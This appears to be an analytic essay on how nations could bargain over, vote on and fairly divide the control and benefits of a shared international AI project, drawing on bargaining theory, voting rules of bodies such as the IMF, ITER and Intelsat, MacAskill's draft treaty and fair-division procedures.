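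The European Union's 27 members might do better to sign separately if the shared AI needs every one of them and all signatories have equal weight. A bloc makes more sense if Europe could plausibly build a strong AI of its own. Under the rule for group threats in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025), being able to build its own AI helps Europe only if that AI would be worth more than the share it would get otherwise. Members might also gain by coordinating separate deals. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues find that two cable television operators in different markets can gain bargaining power by negotiating with broadcasters together.

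A treaty could specify how much a bloc's size matters. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its number of members raised to a constant, alpha. If alpha is 0, a bloc counts as one party, and if it is 1, every member counts in full. Suppose B is a bloc of 27 states with the same interests and a fallback of 10. The best x is 65 if alpha is 0, about 48 if it is 0.5, and about 42 if it is 1. The paper's axioms do not determine alpha, so Europe and its partners would have to negotiate it.

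Experimental evidence suggests that a bloc can harm the other side without helping its own members. In *Unity suggests strength* (2003), two players bargained with a third, either separately or as a joint venture. Bargaining jointly had no significant effect on the partners' payoffs, but the third player earned less because the partners became more ambitious and talks broke down more often. People bargaining in a laboratory are very different from governments, but a breakdown in talks over a shared AI would do much more harm than one in an experiment.

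How a group approves a deal may matter more than the group's size. Bates White's *Group Bargaining A Model of International Treaty Ratification* summarises a model in which larger groups gain no more in total than smaller ones. In the model, a group gains more, and divides its gains more equally, when more of its members must ratify the treaty. A group that leaves the decision to delegates gets a smaller share and divides it less equally.

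### People without a seat

Population weights make sense only if governments represent their people. If B is a dictatorship, its 400 million citizens give its ruler a weight of 0.8, even if most of them oppose what the ruler wants from the AI. Posner assumes that dictators take as much as they can while leaving people just enough to prevent a revolt. Dictators still have a reason to sign treaties that make their countries richer, because they can tax the proceeds. Posner thinks such treaties rarely hurt the citizens of dictatorships or help them much.

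Governments sometimes bargain for themselves rather than for their citizens. Under the Holy Alliance of 1815, the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia promised to help one another if their own people threatened their thrones. A shared AI that kept every member government in power could likewise satisfy those governments at their citizens' expense. Elections reduce this danger but do not remove it. Posner notes that a democratic government may serve the typical voter and neglect minorities.

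MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore give control to a coalition of democracies. In their simplified model, each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to conspire to do this, the chance falls to 0.16%. That figure assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, which is doubtful because political movements often spread between countries.

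Excluding dictatorships also excludes their citizens, and people in any other country that does not join are left out too. If a third nation loses one point for each unit of capacity that A receives, it loses 65 points under the 65–35 split. The product of A's and B's gains is still 1,250, so the split under the rule stays the same. Posner's extreme example of two states cooperating in a way that harms another is the pact in which Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland.

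MacAskill and Hadshar want countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, because these countries might otherwise steal the AI, neglect safety in trying to catch up, or launch an attack. This gives members little reason to help a country too weak to do any of these things. Such a country would have to rely on the members' generosity, and Posner cites an estimate that American aid policy values a foreigner's life at one two-thousandth of an American's.

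Future people cannot threaten the members or contribute to the project. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that most beings who matter morally do not exist yet, so even a democracy of all living people would leave them out. They use this to argue that a coalition of democracies loses little by excluding other countries. Replacing one ruler with 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about another factor of ten. They are mainly concerned with the diversity of moral views, but the billions of people left out also have interests, which the AI could neglect even if some voter in the coalition shared their views.

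Governments could appoint trustees for future generations and give them a weight in the bargain. The trustees would struggle to set a fallback, because the treaty may affect who is born.

### State consent or individual votes

Posner judges international law by its effect on the welfare of everyone in the world. In his view, a state's interests are only a construct from the interests and values of the people who live there. If that is right, B's 400 million citizens should not get less from a shared AI just because they have a single government.

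The philosopher Peter Singer has proposed that states elect delegates to the United Nations in proportion to their populations, with only one delegate for any state that refuses to hold free elections. Posner replies that India would then have as much voting power as more than 100 other countries combined, and most of those countries would have to approve the change. China would have to let its citizens vote or accept no more power than Iceland, and it could veto the reform. Anyone who proposed a global vote on an AI's objective would face the same obstacles.

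Posner also prefers states because they let groups with different preferences govern themselves, a reason that doesn't depend on what states would accept. A large state can provide courts or defence more cheaply per person, but its people usually disagree more about what they want. A worldwide majority could choose an objective for the AI that whole nations reject, and a rule of state consent would protect those nations.

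This protection doesn't extend to minorities within a country, though. People often agree more with some foreigners than with their political opponents at home, as a commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay observes. A government that consents to an objective may be overruling nearly half its citizens, who might have found many allies in a global vote.

Negotiators can require every state's consent and still weight states by population when they divide the gains. The weighted Nash solution never leaves a party below its fallback. Even with a weight of 0.2, A gets 100, 20 more than it would get alone. A could still hold out for more, as Posner would expect, but its government might accept population weights if enough of its voters cared about the people of B.

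## What happens when states can veto the objective?

If both nations in the example must approve the shared AI's objective, A will block any x below 40 and B will block any x above 90. Each nation's veto guarantees it at least its fallback, but how the two nations split the 50 units that cooperation adds depends largely on who controls the proposals.

Suppose A writes the treaty and B can only accept or reject it. A will propose an x of just under 90, which gives A nearly 180 and B slightly more than the 10 it could get alone. If B writes the treaty, it will propose an x of just over 40, which gives A about 80 and B about 60. A's utility differs by about 100 points between the two cases, even though each nation has the same veto in both.

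The nations could share the power to propose. If a coin toss decides who makes a single final offer, the average x is 65, which is also Nash's solution. If A has an 80% chance of making the offer, the average is 80, the same as when A had a weight of 0.8 in the weighted version of Nash's rule. Even if a clause requires everyone's consent, the terms can therefore be very unequal when one government's officials write every draft.

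In most talks B could refuse and make a counter-offer. When the two sides alternate offers, as in the model by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, the result moves back towards 65. A final offer is more realistic when time is short, or when one partner has already built most of the system and wants the others to sign quickly.

### Unanimity, consensus and supermajorities

Under strict unanimity, every member has to vote in favour. Consensus is slightly weaker, because a proposal passes if no member formally objects. A government that dislikes the proposal can stay silent and tell its voters that it never gave its support. Some organisations give vetoes to only a few members, as the UN Security Council does. Others require a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes.

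A supermajority rule can give a member a veto even if no veto is written into it. If a decision needs 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can block it alone. If it needs two thirds, a member needs just over a third of the votes to block it. If nine members have one vote each, a two-thirds rule requires six votes in favour, so no state has a veto, but any four can block a decision together.

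Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this more to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that both protects members and lets them decide efficiently than to the selfishness of great powers. With a higher threshold, the majority can exploit fewer states, but decisions are slower and harder to reach because more states have to agree.

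Changing the AI's objective can quickly become harder as more states gain a veto. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that nine states are considering a change and each has a 90% chance of finding it acceptable, whatever the others think. All nine will accept it only 39% of the time, while at least six will accept it 99% of the time. With 38 states, the chance of unanimity is below 2%. These figures exaggerate the deadlock, since negotiators can amend a proposal or compensate the last few holdouts. Requiring only six of nine votes makes agreement easier, but it also allows six governments to adopt an objective that harms the other three.

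A state that blocks a proposal may want something other than a better proposal. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) describes how Turkey blocked NATO's planning for the 2011 air campaign in Libya. France wanted political control of the campaign to stay outside NATO. Turkey wanted it inside NATO, where every member must accept a decision and Turkey could therefore restrain France. A state with a veto over an AI's objective could likewise use it to gain ground in a dispute about something else.

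Posner and Sykes expect states with similar interests to choose weaker voting rules, because they have less to fear from being outvoted. If so, states with sharply opposed aims for an AI will insist on strict rules, even though such states are the most likely to deadlock under them.

Posner and Sykes explore quadratic voting as a remedy. Members buy votes, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. A state that cares twice as much about a decision then has a reason to buy about twice as many votes. Posner and Sykes think the idea may be too new and unusual for organisations to adopt soon. In a shared AI project, it would also favour rich governments unless every member received the same budget of credits.

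### Can a veto let a bad objective through?

Requiring unanimity can let dangerous proposals through when each state holds some private evidence. For example, three states might each run their own safety test on a proposed objective. The objective is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each test is right 70% of the time.

Suppose three states each have a veto, and one state's test finds a problem with the objective. Its vote matters only if the other two vote yes, and if they are voting on their own results, both must have found the objective safe. Two good results and one bad one make the objective 70% likely to be safe, so the state might reasonably disregard its own result and approve. But the other two can reason in the same way, so all three may approve an objective even when more than one test found a problem.

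Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found this effect in a 1998 model of juries, where an innocent defendant can be more likely to be convicted under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. A World Economic Forum (2015) article applied their result to decisions about Greece's place in the euro. According to the article, a member voting under unanimity or consensus cannot register a doubt without blocking the whole proposal. Sharing test results before voting would remove much of the problem if governments trusted each other's reports.

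Unanimity does have an advantage for sovereign states, because a government that could have blocked a decision has less reason to ignore it later. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models organisations that cannot force their members to comply, and in that model unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions.

### What is the status quo once the AI is running?

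Vetoes favour whatever happens when the nations don't agree. Before the shared AI exists, that means separate national projects, which give 80 to A and 10 to B. Once the nations have signed at x = 65 and switched the system on, it presumably keeps running at x = 65 until both agree to change it. Any other split is worse for one of them, and that nation will veto it.

Suppose that ten years later B's industry has grown and B could get 50 alone, while A could still get 80. Nash's rule would now give x = 45, with 90 for A and 55 for B. If the old objective continues by default, B remains at 35 unless it can leave. A right to withdraw would in principle restore B's bargaining power, but it would help B little if B had dismantled its own laboratories to join, or if the shared AI were powerful enough to stop B from rebuilding them.

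The treaty could instead make the objective expire every few years, so that the nations go back to separate systems unless both renew it. B would then get its 55, but each renewal would favor whoever drafted the new terms and whichever nation could better survive without the shared AI. Once hospitals and power grids depend on the system, switching it off could leave both nations far worse off than if they had never built it.

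Another possibility is a caretaker objective, under which the AI continues essential work during a dispute but starts nothing new. If this gave each nation 20 units of capacity and left the other 60 idle, A would get 40 and B 20 until they agreed. If bargaining starts from those amounts, Nash's rule gives A 100 and B 50.

| What happens during a dispute | A gets meanwhile | B gets meanwhile | A's utility under Nash's rule | B's utility under Nash's rule |
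|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI continues at x = 65 and neither can leave | 130 | 35 | 130 | 35 |
| Each nation runs its own AI | 80 | 50 | 90 | 55 |
| The shared AI runs with 20 units for each | 40 | 20 | 100 | 50 |

A caretaker objective lets the founders choose the fallbacks for later bargaining, which an arms race would otherwise determine. But they would first have to bargain over the caretaker objective itself, and A would see that it was giving up some of its lead.

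The best default may also depend on the kind of decision. If the AI starts behaving dangerously, waiting for everyone's consent before pausing it could be disastrous. A treaty could let a few states pause the system but require the consent of many to change its objective. A government might use the pause to demand concessions, so the treaty would also need rules for restarting the AI.

### The rules that states have accepted

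Of 266 international organisations that states founded between 1944 and 2005, about 45% used majority voting, 35% used unanimity and 20% gave members different numbers of votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) takes these shares from Blake and Payton's data. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. The level of democracy among the founders made no significant difference.

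The data are limited evidence of how states would set an AI's objective. Blake and Payton recorded the original rule that each organisation's highest body used for regular business, but not the special rules for extraordinary decisions, which are often stricter. Choosing what a powerful AI should pursue would be more like rewriting an organisation's charter than passing its annual work programme.

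States will sometimes join only if they get a veto. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of producers of aluminium ore, and the others accepted a unanimity rule to keep it in. The great powers similarly insisted on vetoes in the UN Security Council. Smaller countries wanted a high voting threshold, so that resolutions would also need support from members without a permanent seat. A substantive resolution now needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. During the Cold War, disagreements between the United States and the Soviet Union often left the Council unable to act.

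The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has a less visible veto. Each member's votes depend mainly on a quota that reflects the size of its economy. Changing the quotas or the founding agreement requires 85% of the votes, and the United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can block a change alone. In December 2010, the IMF's governors approved a package that moved votes towards emerging economies, but it did not take effect until January 2016, after the US Congress agreed to it. A country with a veto over the voting rules can therefore keep its influence long after its share of the world economy has declined.

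ITER, a joint project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, is closer to a shared AI because rivals are developing a technology together. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Votes are weighted by contribution, so the EU has about 45% and each of the others about a tenth. But the members must agree unanimously on the budget, the sharing of costs, the director-general, new members and amendments. They also had to adopt the weighted voting system unanimously.

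ITER, the international fusion reactor project, shows that the United States, China and Russia can accept weighted votes on routine matters if they keep vetoes over the most important ones. But they all want fusion energy, and they can use what they learn in separate national programmes. Setting a shared AI's objective could instead force them to choose between incompatible aims.

Forethought notes that organisations usually apply their strictest rules to money, security and amendments. The choice of a shared AI's objective could affect all three, so governments would probably demand vetoes over it even if they accepted majority voting on everything else.

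### Consensus in the shadow of a vote

Formal rules describe only part of how organisations make decisions. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) assembled data on 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decisions by consensus. Many of these organisations can vote if consensus fails, and their members know who would win, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more states have a veto.

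Almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters (Payton, 2010), but they often decide by consensus instead. The IMF's executive board, for example, rarely votes. A consensus there usually means that the directors in favour already have enough votes to win and the others see no point in forcing a vote.

Suppose the two nations in the example set up a council that seeks consensus but decides by simple majority when it cannot reach one, and A holds 60% of the votes. A could win a vote for an x of just under 90, which would still leave B slightly better off inside the project than outside. A therefore has no reason to accept less while the council seeks consensus, except goodwill or a wish to keep B's help, so B could join every consensus and still get almost none of the gains.

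Consensus has drawbacks even where it works. In a survey that Forethought summarises, people who worked for international organisations associated consensus rules with a weaker ability to solve problems. The survey measured opinions rather than results, and organisations may adopt consensus because their problems are already hard.

### Intelsat and the veto that expired

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was so far ahead in the technology that it could have built the system alone. But it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology.

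The interim agreement allocated votes according to expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii raised the US share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so it could win any ordinary vote and could never be outvoted.

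Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. But for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone.

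This clause gave the Europeans, if they stayed together, a temporary veto. They could make the Americans wait two months for a launch, so the most they could extract was whatever avoiding that wait was worth to the Americans. A permanent veto would have let them hold out for much more. In a shared AI project, a 60-day delay might be trivial or serious, depending on how close any competitors were.

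Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous. Perhaps the members largely agreed about satellites, or perhaps the Europeans saw little reason to oppose proposals that would eventually pass anyway. The voting record doesn't show which explanation is right.

The Europeans accepted unfavourable terms partly because the agreement was temporary. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power when they negotiated the permanent arrangements. These took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40% and required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. After a transition, the private American company that had managed the system also lost that role.

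Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make this trade over AI if it expects its dominance to grow. Its partners should also be more wary of the trade. A promise to renegotiate helped Europe because Europe's alternatives were improving, but if a shared AI widened the American lead, its partners would renegotiate from a weaker position than when they signed.

### A draft treaty with an American veto

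William MacAskill adapted Intelsat's rules for a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would develop artificial general intelligence, and its members would agree not to train frontier systems outside it without permission. MacAskill calls the plan a best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong. It is still unusually useful because it includes voting rules, which most proposals for an international project leave out.

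The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each founder's voting power would depend on its equity, though some equity would be non-voting.

| Who holds the equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
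| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

A country would be in good standing if it had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among these countries, and half by population. The draft lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, which suggests that non-members would get a share of the profits but no votes. If they did get votes, and there were 190 of them, each would get less than 0.03% from the half divided equally.

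Under MacAskill's proposal, most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the AI's alignment targets, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States could block any major decision alone, because its 52% is well over a third. With all eight other founders it would have 67%, just above two thirds. If those eight held equal stakes of about 1.9%, losing one would leave the group with 65%, and it would need votes from elsewhere. Under the founders' test, any four founders could also block a change. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands could therefore together stop a new objective that the United States wanted, though none of them could do so alone under that test.

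These sums assume that all the equity carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% carried votes, only 77 points of equity would vote. The American 52 would be 67.5% of them, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The American share would be the same at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. If the reserved 10% carried no votes either, the American share would be 78%, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed an ally to reach two thirds.

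The founders' test may therefore be the only real limit on American control of the objective. It appears in MacAskill's proposal, but the treaty text in the appendix omits it, perhaps by mistake, and requires only two thirds of the vote. Read literally, that text could allow the United States to change the AI's objective alone.

Control over the AI's capacity could also undermine a veto over its objective. The list of major decisions includes constraints on the AI's constitution, the deployment of models and the release of their weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), but not the division of computing power among the members' projects. If that division counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could choose x by itself. The other founders could retaliate by refusing to approve the next deployment, but this would also delay their own benefits.

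MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards, since a vote cannot stop a government that controls the machines. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches. The model's weights would be encrypted and split among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

If any one leader could use the kill switches alone, every founder could veto the AI's continued operation. That would make it harder for the United States to seize the system, but it would also let New Zealand threaten to switch off a system that much of the world economy might depend on. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce this danger but give smaller founders less protection.

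The arrangement would be temporary, like Intelsat's. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The United States might accept some limits in exchange for money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The Netherlands and the other chip-making countries could threaten to withhold equipment, which gives them leverage beyond their share of the votes.

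### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has promoted a different model, in which members have equal votes and no state has a formal veto. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Magliveras (2026) explains that the organization's council must first seek consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a proposal passes if two thirds of the members present and voting support it. The quorum is two thirds of all members.

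If all 29 signatories joined, only the minimum of 20 attended and all of those voted, 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras says 13, but two thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.) Fewer than half the members could therefore decide for the whole organisation. Members would have equal votes even though they would contribute different amounts to the budget, based on classes taken from the Universal Postal Union.

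The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries about what would happen if few other states followed. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could pass a decision if the other abstained. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, China's foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

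If all 38 joined and voted, a contested proposal would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 allies to block one. China can probably accept this because the organisation will not run a powerful shared AI. Its tasks are civilian and include training, technical standards and coordination of national policies. A member that dislikes its decisions can also leave with a year's notice. Western powers accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, for similar reasons. It was mostly a forum for negotiation, and they could withdraw easily.

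China also has influence beyond its voting rights. Magliveras describes the organisation as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. If China continues to write most of the proposals, it may have little need for a veto.

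## When can nations divide the benefits instead of agreeing on one objective?

Voting rules matter most when every nation has to live with the same decision. Nations that cannot agree on what a shared AI should pursue could instead divide the benefits. If they split its computing time, for example, one nation could use its share for medicine and another for flood forecasts, without needing each other's approval.

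Nations can divide things that one nation can have without every other nation having them too. Computing time, revenue and equity in the project are easy to split, and so are resources that the AI makes it possible to reach, such as minerals in space. But all nations share the same level of risk. If the project trains a model that escapes human control, every nation suffers, including any that voted for more caution. A common climate policy also applies to every nation at once, as do the AI's basic rules, such as whether it may help anyone design a pathogen.

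Payments between nations make the two groups harder to separate. A nation that thinks the project is too dangerous cannot buy a lower level of risk for itself alone, but the others can pay it to accept the level they want. Computing time can also be harder to split than it looks if one government objects to how the other uses its share, as in the earlier case of surveillance.

### What counts as a fair share

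A division is proportional if each of n parties thinks its share is worth at least 1/n of the whole. It is envy-free if no party would rather have someone else's share. Each party judges by its own values, so neither test requires comparing utilities across nations.

If the nations divide everything and the values of the parts add up, testing for equal shares and testing for envy give the same result for two nations, because a nation that thinks it has at least half cannot think the other has more. With three nations, the results can differ. For example, B might value its own share at 35% of the whole, A's at 20% and C's at 45%, so that B has more than a third by its own estimate but still envies C.

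In their usual form, both tests give the parties equal claims and ignore what each could get alone. In the example of 100 units of capacity, an equal split passes both tests, but A would refuse it if its fallback were above 100. Negotiators could give A a claim to more than half, but they would again have to argue about population, contribution and power.

### One cuts, the other chooses

Two children can share a cake without a referee if one cuts it and the other picks a piece. The cutter can guarantee what they consider half by making two pieces they value equally, and the chooser gets what they consider at least half by taking the piece they prefer.

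Nations usually want different things. Suppose nations A and B are splitting control of the AI's work in three fields, and each divides 100 points among the fields to show its priorities.

| Field | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate modelling | 20 | 45 |
| Drug discovery | 50 | 35 |
| Automation | 30 | 20 |

If A cuts without knowing B's priorities, it could put drug discovery in one pile and climate modelling and automation in the other, because each pile is worth 50 points to A. B then takes the second pile, which it values at 65. If B cuts, it could put climate modelling and a quarter of automation in one pile. A then takes the other pile, which it values at 72.5, and B is left with 50.

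So choosing is better than cutting, unless the cutter knows what the other side wants. If A knew B's points, it could make the same piles that B would have made, add a little to the one it wants B to take, and keep almost 72.5 for itself. Cut-and-choose can also miss a division that is better for one side and no worse for the other. When A cuts without knowing B's points, A gets 50 and B gets 65, but another division would give A 51.4 and B the same 65.

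States have put a version of this procedure into a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Anyone who wants to mine the international seabed must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. The applicant divides it into two parts "of equal estimated commercial value" and hands over its survey data on both. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining there, then has 45 days to choose a part. It reserves that part for its own mining arm, the Enterprise, or for developing countries, and the applicant keeps the other.

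The applicant has no reason to put all the good ore on one side, since it doesn't know which side it will get. The rule about data matters just as much, because without it the Authority would have to choose without knowing what each side held. Under the original text, miners also had to offer their technology on fair commercial terms to the Enterprise and to developing countries that took up reserved sites. A 1994 agreement that changed the convention's mining rules dropped this duty. Without the technology, a site on the ocean floor is worth little to a poor country, and computing time could likewise be worth little to a country with few engineers.

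### How the seabed rule worked in practice

The rule did produce a large stock of reserved seabed. Most of it contains polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. According to a policy brief from the International Seabed Authority (2024), twelve contributions of nodule fields added up to about 1.39 million square kilometres. The Authority had allocated about 502,000 of these to contractors from seven countries: Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica. China was on both sides of the arrangement, since Chinese organisations had also contributed sites. (The brief gives two different figures for what remained, about 839,000 and 963,000 square kilometres.)

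Finding two sites of equal value was harder than the treaty's wording suggests. Samples were 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some areas and up to 100 in others, and surveyors had used different methods. The Authority concluded that the data were too sparse to classify the deposits in the usual way. Applicants for polymetallic sulphides, another type of deposit, had so much trouble that the Authority's council let them offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead of a site. Every sulphide applicant chose that option, as did three of the four contractors for cobalt-rich crusts.

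This is a useful precedent for AI because governments can divide equity into equal shares without knowing what the project will be worth. If they divided a very capable system's time instead, they could argue for a long time over whether two blocks of it were equal, because nobody can say what a year of that time will be worth.

Reserving a site for developing countries does not ensure that their people benefit. Greenpeace International (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, complains that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, gained access to areas reserved for developing countries. Small island states can sponsor a foreign company's subsidiary, and if the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the value those states would keep.

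The International Seabed Authority states that nobody is mining the international seabed commercially, so there is no value to keep yet. The Authority's council delayed the mining rules again at a meeting in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The procedure for dividing sites has been in use for decades, but no one has tested whether the two halves earn similar amounts.

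The larger threat comes from the United States, which never joined the convention. Since an executive order in 2025, companies have been applying to Washington for rights to the same ocean floor. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) covers the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific that attracts many miners. Companies had claimed or received through the United States an area there about half the size of what the Authority had designated. The Metals Company expects a US decision on its own application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

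The convention's rule divides the seabed as if everyone had an equal claim to it, which works only while the states with the technology have no better alternative. A miner that can get a licence elsewhere does not have to find a second site and give it away. A country that could build advanced AI alone could likewise avoid sharing the benefits.

### Dividing by priorities

The adjusted winner procedure, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed and describe in *Fair Division* (1996), makes use of differences in what two parties want. Each party secretly spreads 100 points over the items in dispute, as A and B did above, and each item initially goes to whoever gave it more points. A gets drug discovery and automation, worth 80 points to it in total, and B gets climate modelling, worth 45 points to it.

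A is ahead, so it now has to give something back. The procedure takes first from the item on which the two sides' points are closest in proportion, because moving it costs A least for each point that B gains. A values drug discovery at 50/35, or 1.43 times as much as B does, and automation at 1.5 times as much, so A gives up part of drug discovery. If f is the fraction that moves, the totals are equal when

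80 − 50f = 45 + 35f,

which makes f about 41%. Each nation then has 59.4 points. Taking from automation instead would have required moving 70% of it, and each side would have ended with 59.

Brams and Taylor proved that for two parties the result is always Pareto optimal and envy-free, gives both the same number of points, and requires them to split at most one item. The proof assumes that the value of several items together is the sum of their points, so it fails if, say, drug discovery is worth much more to a nation that also controls automation. Both parties must also report their points honestly, and a government that can guess the other's priorities may gain by misstating its own.

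Equal points do not mean equal benefits, because the rules give each side 100 points however much it stands to gain. A score of 59.4 means only that each nation gets 59.4% of what it would have had from controlling everything. Adjusted winner therefore gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with both fallbacks set to zero. Fallbacks matter here as they do in the bargaining rules. In the example of 100 units of capacity, A could get 40% of its maximum alone and B could get 10%. With fallbacks of 40 and 10 points, the product of the gains is largest when A gives nothing back.

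| How the nations divide the three fields | A's points | B's points | Does B envy A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each field | 50 | 50 | No |
| Adjusted winner | 59.4 | 59.4 | No |
| Largest product, fallbacks of zero | 72.1 | 50.5 | No |
| Largest product, fallbacks of 40 and 10 | 80 | 45 | Yes |
| Largest total | 80 | 45 | Yes |

All five rows leave each nation better off than it would be alone, so the need for consent doesn't rule any of them out. But in the last two rows, B values A's share at 55 points and its own at only 45. A division that both governments would sign can therefore fail the basic tests of fairness.

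### A test on Camp David

In *Camp David: Was the Agreement Fair?* (1996), Brams and Jeffrey Togman applied adjusted winner to the 1978 talks in which Egypt and Israel agreed on the outline of a peace treaty with American mediation. They identified six issues and estimated how each side would have divided its points among them.

| Issue | Israel | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967 | 35 | 55 |
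| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 |
| West Bank and Gaza Strip | 20 | 10 |
| Formal link between the peace and the Palestinian question | 10 | 5 |
| Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 |

Egypt gets 75 points from winning Sinai and Palestinian rights, and Israel gets 60 from winning the other four issues. Giving Israel a sixth of Sinai evens the totals at about 65.8 points each. The real agreement looked similar. Egypt recovered all of Sinai but accepted limits on its forces there, and one can read those limits as Israel's sixth of Sinai.

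The exercise shows that negotiators could have put a bitter dispute over territory and recognition into this form, and that the deal they reached was close to a fair one if the estimated priorities are right. It is much weaker evidence that the procedure would have produced the deal, because Brams and Togman chose the points almost twenty years later, knowing how the talks had ended. If they had given Israel 20 points for Sinai and 35 for the West Bank and Gaza, both sides would have started with 75, and Egypt would not have had to give Israel anything in Sinai. The Palestinians had no points, so their rights counted only because Egypt cared about them. The interests of any country left out of an AI treaty would likewise count only if a country in the treaty cared about them.

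### Decisions that everyone has to share

Some items cannot be split, such as a single top post or a licence that only one country can hold. An envy-free division may then be impossible, since two nations that want the same indivisible item cannot both have it. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016), Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that even with such items, maximising the product of the parties' utilities gives a division that is Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good, meaning that if one party envies another's share, removing some single item from that share would end the envy. The theorem again assumes that the values of separate items add up.

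Vincent Conitzer, Rupert Freeman and Nisarg Shah extended this work in *Fair Public Decision Making* (2017) to choices that affect everyone, such as an AI's basic rules. All parties share the outcome of such a choice, so they have no separate shares to envy. Proportionality still applies and requires that each of n parties get at least 1/n of the utility it would have if it won every decision.

Suppose three nations, A, B and C, must settle three rules: whether the AI may help police with mass surveillance, whether it may advise armed forces, and whether it publishes its biological research. A and C agree on all three rules, and B wants the opposite on each. A and C each give the rules 35, 35 and 30 points, while B gives them 30, 30 and 40.

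By majority vote, A and C win all three decisions and B gets nothing. Maximising the total gives the same result. The product of their points would then be 100 × 100 × 0, or zero, so the product rule has to let B win at least one decision. If B wins on biological research, the product is 70 × 70 × 40, or 196,000, compared with only 126,750 if B wins on surveillance instead. B therefore wins the decision it cares about most and gets 40 of its 100 possible points, which is more than a third.

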